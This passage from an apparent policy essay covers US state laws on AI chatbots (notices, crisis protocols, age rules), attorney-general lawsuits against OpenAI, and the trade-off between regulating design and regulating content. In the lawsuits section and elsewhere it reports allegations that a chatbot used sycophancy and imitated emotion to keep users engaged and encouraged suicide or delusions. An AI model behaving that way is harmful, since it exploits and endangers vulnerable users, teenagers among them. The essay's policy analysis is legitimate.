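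California also requires operators to take steps to keep sexually explicit material from minors and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The California and New York laws both exempt tools such as customer-service bots. It is less clear whether they cover a general assistant like ChatGPT. Such an assistant can sustain a relationship, which suggests that California's law covers it, but a company could argue that it didn't design the product to simulate one, which matters more in New York.

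Other states followed in 2026. Washington's law requires hourly notices for minors and restricts techniques that make them emotionally attached. It is enforceable under the state's consumer-protection act. Oregon's law lets injured users sue. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

The evidence that the notices work is weak. A chat can change someone's opinions long before a three-hour notice appears, since the political experiments did so within minutes. Knowing that the chatbot is a machine may not help much, because validation in the quarrel experiments had about the same effect whether people thought a person or a chatbot had written it. The notices barely inconvenience users and may help someone who has come to believe that a character is real, but such beliefs are a small part of the problem.

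The crisis procedures address a more serious harm, but publishing them doesn't guarantee that they work in practice. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) reports a failure of a voluntary safeguard. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. ChatGPT did refuse explicit sexual role-play.

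California's extra duties apply only when an operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. OpenAI has gone further by estimating users' ages and treating users as under 18 when it is unsure, so some adults will have to prove their age to get the full product.

### The attorneys general

The state lawsuits against OpenAI rely mostly on another kind of law. Florida sued in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. These eight states coordinated their suits and share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. Each state filed in its own courts, so nine judges may rule differently on similar claims.

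The states' main charge in October was that OpenAI deceived parents and other users by promising a safe product while knowing of serious dangers, including bad medical advice and the encouragement of suicide and delusions. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to keep people engaged. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In another suit, Texas accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

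OpenAI had rejected the engagement charge before any of these states sued. In its August 2025 post, it wrote that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. A dependent user would also return often, so internal records of what OpenAI rewarded would be better evidence than the post.

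In court, OpenAI has disputed causation in the Raine case, and it answered Oregon's later suit by pointing to its safeguards. These defenses may not be equally useful against a state that alleges deception. The state must mainly show what OpenAI promised and what it knew, and may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. A company could therefore reduce its risk from such a suit by promising less, without making its product any safer.

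### Regulating design or content

Content rules forbid certain output, such as encouragement of suicide, while design rules govern how the product works, including what it remembers, how it handles teenagers' accounts and what its developer trains it to maximise.

Design rules can address harms that build up over a conversation. A chatbot may agree with a frightened person two hundred times without writing a sentence that a legislature could sensibly ban. Design rules may also be more likely to survive in American courts, which are suspicious of laws restricting speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's death to proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Other courts may disagree.

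Much of a chatbot's design, though, consists of words, so a rule against encouraging dependence has to distinguish a kind reply from a manipulative one. A cautious company might make its product colder to everyone, and Clara would then lose some real relief from loneliness. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, and he warned that it could amount to a total ban for minors.

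Detailed design rules can also write weak remedies into law. Legislators required a reminder every three hours without good evidence that it changes anything, and a company that shows the reminder has complied. I think a better rule would require companies to test their products in long, personal conversations, including ones where distress emerges gradually, and to publish the failure rates. Each company could then choose between a cap, a router and better training. Regulators would need some tests with real people, because simulated patients in the Oxford medical trial did much better than the human participants.
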